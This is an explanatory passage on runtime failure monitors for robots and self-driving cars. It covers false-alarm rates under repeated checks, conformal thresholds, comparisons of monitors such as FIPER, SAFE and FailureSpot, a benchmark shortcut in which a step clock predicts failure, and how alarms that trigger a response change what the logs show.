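A monitor on a car or a robot computes a new score every second or faster throughout a drive or task, and a single high score can set off an alarm. A false alarm rate that looks low in a test can therefore produce unbearably frequent alarms in use. The alarm also has to come early enough for a person or another program to respond.

### Repeated checks

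Suppose a driving monitor checks one-second windows and raises a false alarm in 5% of them. If the windows are independent, an hour of normal driving brings

$$3{,}600 \times 0.05 = 180$$

false alarms, or one every 20 seconds. The chance of getting through a single minute without one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. To average one false alarm per hour, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.03% per window.

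Real windows aren't independent, because a car in a tunnel now will probably still be there a second later. The average is still 180 flagged windows per hour, but if they come in runs of ten, the driver gets 18 interruptions instead of 180.

One remedy is to raise the alarm only after three flagged windows in a row. If false flags occur independently, this leaves about one false alarm every two hours. But if they come in runs of ten, all 18 runs still trigger the alarm, so the rule barely helps. It also delays correct alarms by two seconds, which matters a lot if the warning comes only one to three seconds before the failure, as in the ThirdEye tests. And if the monitor has an independent 80% chance of flagging each window before a failure, it will flag three given windows in a row only 51% of the time.

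A monitor can instead add up its recent scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared several ways of using the scores from their robot monitor, FIPER. When the monitor used each moment's score separately, it raised false alarms on most successful runs. Adding up the scores in a sliding window greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed the correct ones only slightly. Adding up all scores since the start of a run made the alarms come much later.

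### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole run, however many checks the run includes. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record M successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm.
3. Sort the M highest scores from low to high and use the one in position k as the threshold, where

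$$k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and δ = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores. If the next successful run is under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places among the others. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. Unlike SelfOracle's threshold, this one doesn't depend on the scores following a particular distribution.

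Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also applies per run, so a 5% limit on one-minute tasks still allows an average of three false alarms in an hour of successful work. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, and Römer and colleagues had only ten for each of their two real-world tasks.

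Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because a new run is then no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places. Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the size of objects and their positions in many of their test runs. They averaged their results over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so the average limit was 5.5%. These are FIPER's results with three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest run |
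|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with the guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Changes during the run, with the guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Changes during the run, without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Even the thresholds with the guarantee produced two to three times as many false alarms as the limit allows. FIPER's main results use the last threshold, which treats each moment separately and so doesn't account for repeated checks. It catches far more failures, and catches them earlier, but interrupts one in three successful runs.

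*SAFE* had a similar problem when it applied thresholds set on familiar tasks to new ones. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks but was higher on the other three. An operator who moves a robot to a new task would need to record successful runs of that task to restore the guarantee.

### Hidden states and planned actions

The programs that control these robots, called policies, turn camera images into movements. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that also follow written instructions. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. A monitor can therefore read both the policy's internal features and the planned movements before the robot moves.

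FIPER uses both. To recognize unfamiliar scenes, it trains a small network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, using the policy's internal features from successful runs. The small network imitates poorly on features unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between the two networks' outputs is a warning.

FIPER measures uncertainty about the next movements by sampling between 30 and 256 plans at each step. It divides the space around the robot into cells and computes the entropy, in bits, of the planned hand positions over these cells. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each half in its own cell, the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the two routes are far apart. If the plans are scattered evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the scene and the plans look abnormal.

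Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no false alarm. Across five tasks, the planned movements alone scored 0.74, the internal features alone 0.67, and the combination 0.78. FIPER could therefore achieve most of its performance from the policy's output alone, although sampling so many plans takes considerable computation.

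*SAFE* uses only the hidden states in a VLA's last layer. The paper compares it with STAC-Single, which checks whether each new plan agrees with the unused part of the previous one. On new tasks in the three simulated set-ups where both methods work, the simpler version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.74 for STAC-Single. On a real robot, the scores were 0.64 and 0.38. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten plans makes the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

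Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, found a smaller advantage for hidden states. They tested monitors on three VLAs and asked two questions: whether the run would eventually fail, and whether the robot was already failing at a given moment. These are the AUROCs on new tasks:

| | π0, run | π0, moment | π0-FAST, run | π0-FAST, moment | OpenVLA, run | OpenVLA, moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
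| SAFE, simple network | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.819 | 0.545 | 0.647 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.677 |
| STAC-Single (actions only) | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.839 | | |
| ActProbe (actions only) | 0.695 | 0.554 | | | 0.585 | 0.646 |
| FailureSpot, simple network | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.503 | 0.630 |

The best check that used only actions judged whole runs about as well as SAFE on all three policies. SAFE was clearly better at judging single moments only on π0. It may have done worse here than in its original test because it was trained on three tasks instead of seven.

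FailureSpot also reads hidden states, but it is trained on better labels. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot is still doing well. For a small share of the runs, Ma and colleagues had people mark when the robot went off course. They also pretrained the monitor to recognize suspicious patterns in the planned movements. This helped a lot on π0, but on OpenVLA the monitor still couldn't predict which runs would fail.

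Policies also fail in different ways, so no single check suits them all. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often repeats a failed grasp, π0-FAST swings its arm around, and OpenVLA freezes. A frozen robot's successive plans agree perfectly, so a consistency check would miss the failure. Sentinel, a monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore combines a consistency check with a model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress.

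*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much camera images add to a monitor that already has the robot's position and actions. In 1,248 simulated runs, adding a score for unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 the study set in advance as a useful gain. The test covered just two tasks, and the actions already reflect some of what the policy saw.

### Early warnings and clocks

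SAFE often raised an alarm before a person watching the recording would have intervened. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult task or an awkward starting position. They could help an operator decide whether to let the robot begin, but they don't indicate when to stop it.

FIPER's correct alarms came, on average, 30% of the way through the longest possible run. This figure measures time from the start of the run, not lead time before the failure. An alarm at 30% is early if the robot drops a block at 60% but too late if it drops the block at 10%.

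Ma and colleagues did mark when failures began, and at FailureSpot's most accurate threshold, the average alarm time was earlier than the average failure time. But the average can be early even when individual alarms are badly timed. If two failures both begin at 50 seconds and the alarms come at 10 and 80 seconds, the average alarm is five seconds early, although one alarm was far too early and the other too late. The share of failures with an alarm in a suitable window beforehand would be more informative.

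Many robot tests also contain a shortcut. A run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Any run that is still going near the time limit is therefore probably a failure. Li and colleagues replaced FIPER's scores with a clock that only counted steps and otherwise kept the method the same:

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock |
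|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks without using any data from the robot. Time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues introduced, makes it harder for a clock to score well because late alarms earn less credit. A failure caught at time t in a test with maximum length T earns 1 − t/T instead of 1. By this measure, FIPER clearly beat the clock on two tasks and roughly matched it on the other three.

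To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes with another policy. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run lasted the same time, and rose to 0.965 when they stopped runs at success and changed nothing else.

A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at a given time. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs left to measure it. Elapsed time alone gives 0.5 here by definition, so FIPER provided some information beyond elapsed time at that point, but not much.

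SAFE addresses this problem by cutting every run to the length of the shortest one for the same task. That removes the clock's advantage within each task but leaves differences between tasks. Using SAFE's published simulation data, Li and colleagues predicted failure from the task alone with an AUROC of 0.843. This prediction requires past results for the same task, so it can't explain SAFE's performance on new tasks.

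A monitor might warn earlier by predicting what an action will do. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognize failure in the current scene and another to predict how a planned action will change that scene. The monitor can then estimate the risk before the robot moves.

### Matching the response to the alarm

The amount of warning needed depends on the response. Suppose a monitor's score first rises six seconds before a car crashes, and the monitor waits two seconds to confirm the rise. The remaining four seconds may be enough for the car to slow down, but not for a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel.

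| Response | Time it needs | Cost of a false alarm | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or change the plan | Usually seconds | Delay, or danger from cars behind | The new plan relies on the same faulty perception |
| Hand control to a person | Several seconds or more | An interruption, and less trust in later alarms | The person isn't paying attention |
| Send an answer for review | Minutes to days | The reviewer's time | The reviewer overlooks the error |
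| Pass a question to a stronger model | Usually seconds | Extra computation | The stronger model makes the same mistake |

Language models often have the advantage that an answer can wait. In the studies of financial answers and of routing between models, a false alarm cost only some extra work. If each review costs c and catching an error saves L, reviewing flagged answers pays whenever

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{L}$$

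If a review costs $5 and an undetected error costs $100, one correct alarm in 20 is enough to break even. An alarm that triggers hard braking needs much higher precision, because a needless stop can itself cause an accident.

Cars can avoid some unnecessary fail-safe maneuvers by responding only to perception errors that make their current plan unsafe. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that performing a fail-safe maneuver for every perception error is impractical. Missing a parked car far from the planned path may be harmless, while missing a pedestrian on it could be fatal. Their network, SPARQ, receives the approximate location of the missed object from another monitor, evaluates whether the current plan is still safe and, if it isn't, suggests a different one.

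SPARQ runs 42 times per second, with a false alarm rate of 8.1% and a miss rate of 8.5% on recorded driving data. If it checked safe plans continuously at that speed, it would wrongly reject more than 12,000 of them per hour. Successive scenes are nearly identical, so these rejections would probably cause far fewer separate interruptions, but an operator can't work out how many from the per-check rate.

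Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, judge a monitor by how much it reduces hazards and how much it still lets the car drive. They need both measures because a monitor could prevent every driving hazard by never letting the car drive. Their monitor learns readable rules about the conditions in which a vision system is reliable, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime. On their driving data, it balanced the two better than the monitors they compared it with.

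### When alarms change what happens

Most of these results come from recordings, in which an alarm has no effect. SAFE, for example, mentions stopping the robot or handing control to a person, but tests neither. A recording can't show what would have happened after an alarm triggered a response.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 drives would end in a crash. On recordings, a monitor flags 8 of these and 50 of the others, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 14%. If the monitor is then connected to the brakes and braking prevents all 8 crashes, the log will show two crashes without an alarm and 58 alarms on drives that ended safely. Recall and precision calculated from that log would both be zero, although the monitor worked as well as before. Conversely, if needless braking causes a crash, the false alarm will look correct in the log.

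Responding to alarms can also have effects that a recording doesn't capture. A robot that backs away from an object may get a view of it that is new to the monitor, which may set off another alarm. People who have dealt with many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that could intervene in a driving simulator. They planted faults in the car's high-level commands, which could make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. When a monitor rejected a command, the car kept to its lane and slowed down. Each monitor faced 108 drives:

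| Monitor | Faults detected | Interventions per drive | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 41% | 30 | 44% |
| Checks for collisions using ORCA | 0% | 50 | 40% |
| Predicts the mission's future state | 59% | 5 | 73% |

The monitor of the current state detected 41% of the faults but didn't improve the success rate, often because it intervened after the mission was already in serious trouble. The predictive monitor intervened far less often and raised the success rate by 29 percentage points. It had the advantage of access to the mission's rules, so it didn't have to infer trouble from hidden states or saliency maps.

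A live test of a learned monitor could use the same design. In a simulator, researchers can start each run twice from the same state, once with the alarms connected to a response and once without, and count the failures the response prevented and those it caused. On real robots, where no two runs are identical, they could ignore a random share of the alarms in tasks where failure is harmless. In another group of runs, they should trigger the same response at random times, since a response such as slowing down might help even when the alarm has nothing to do with the failure.
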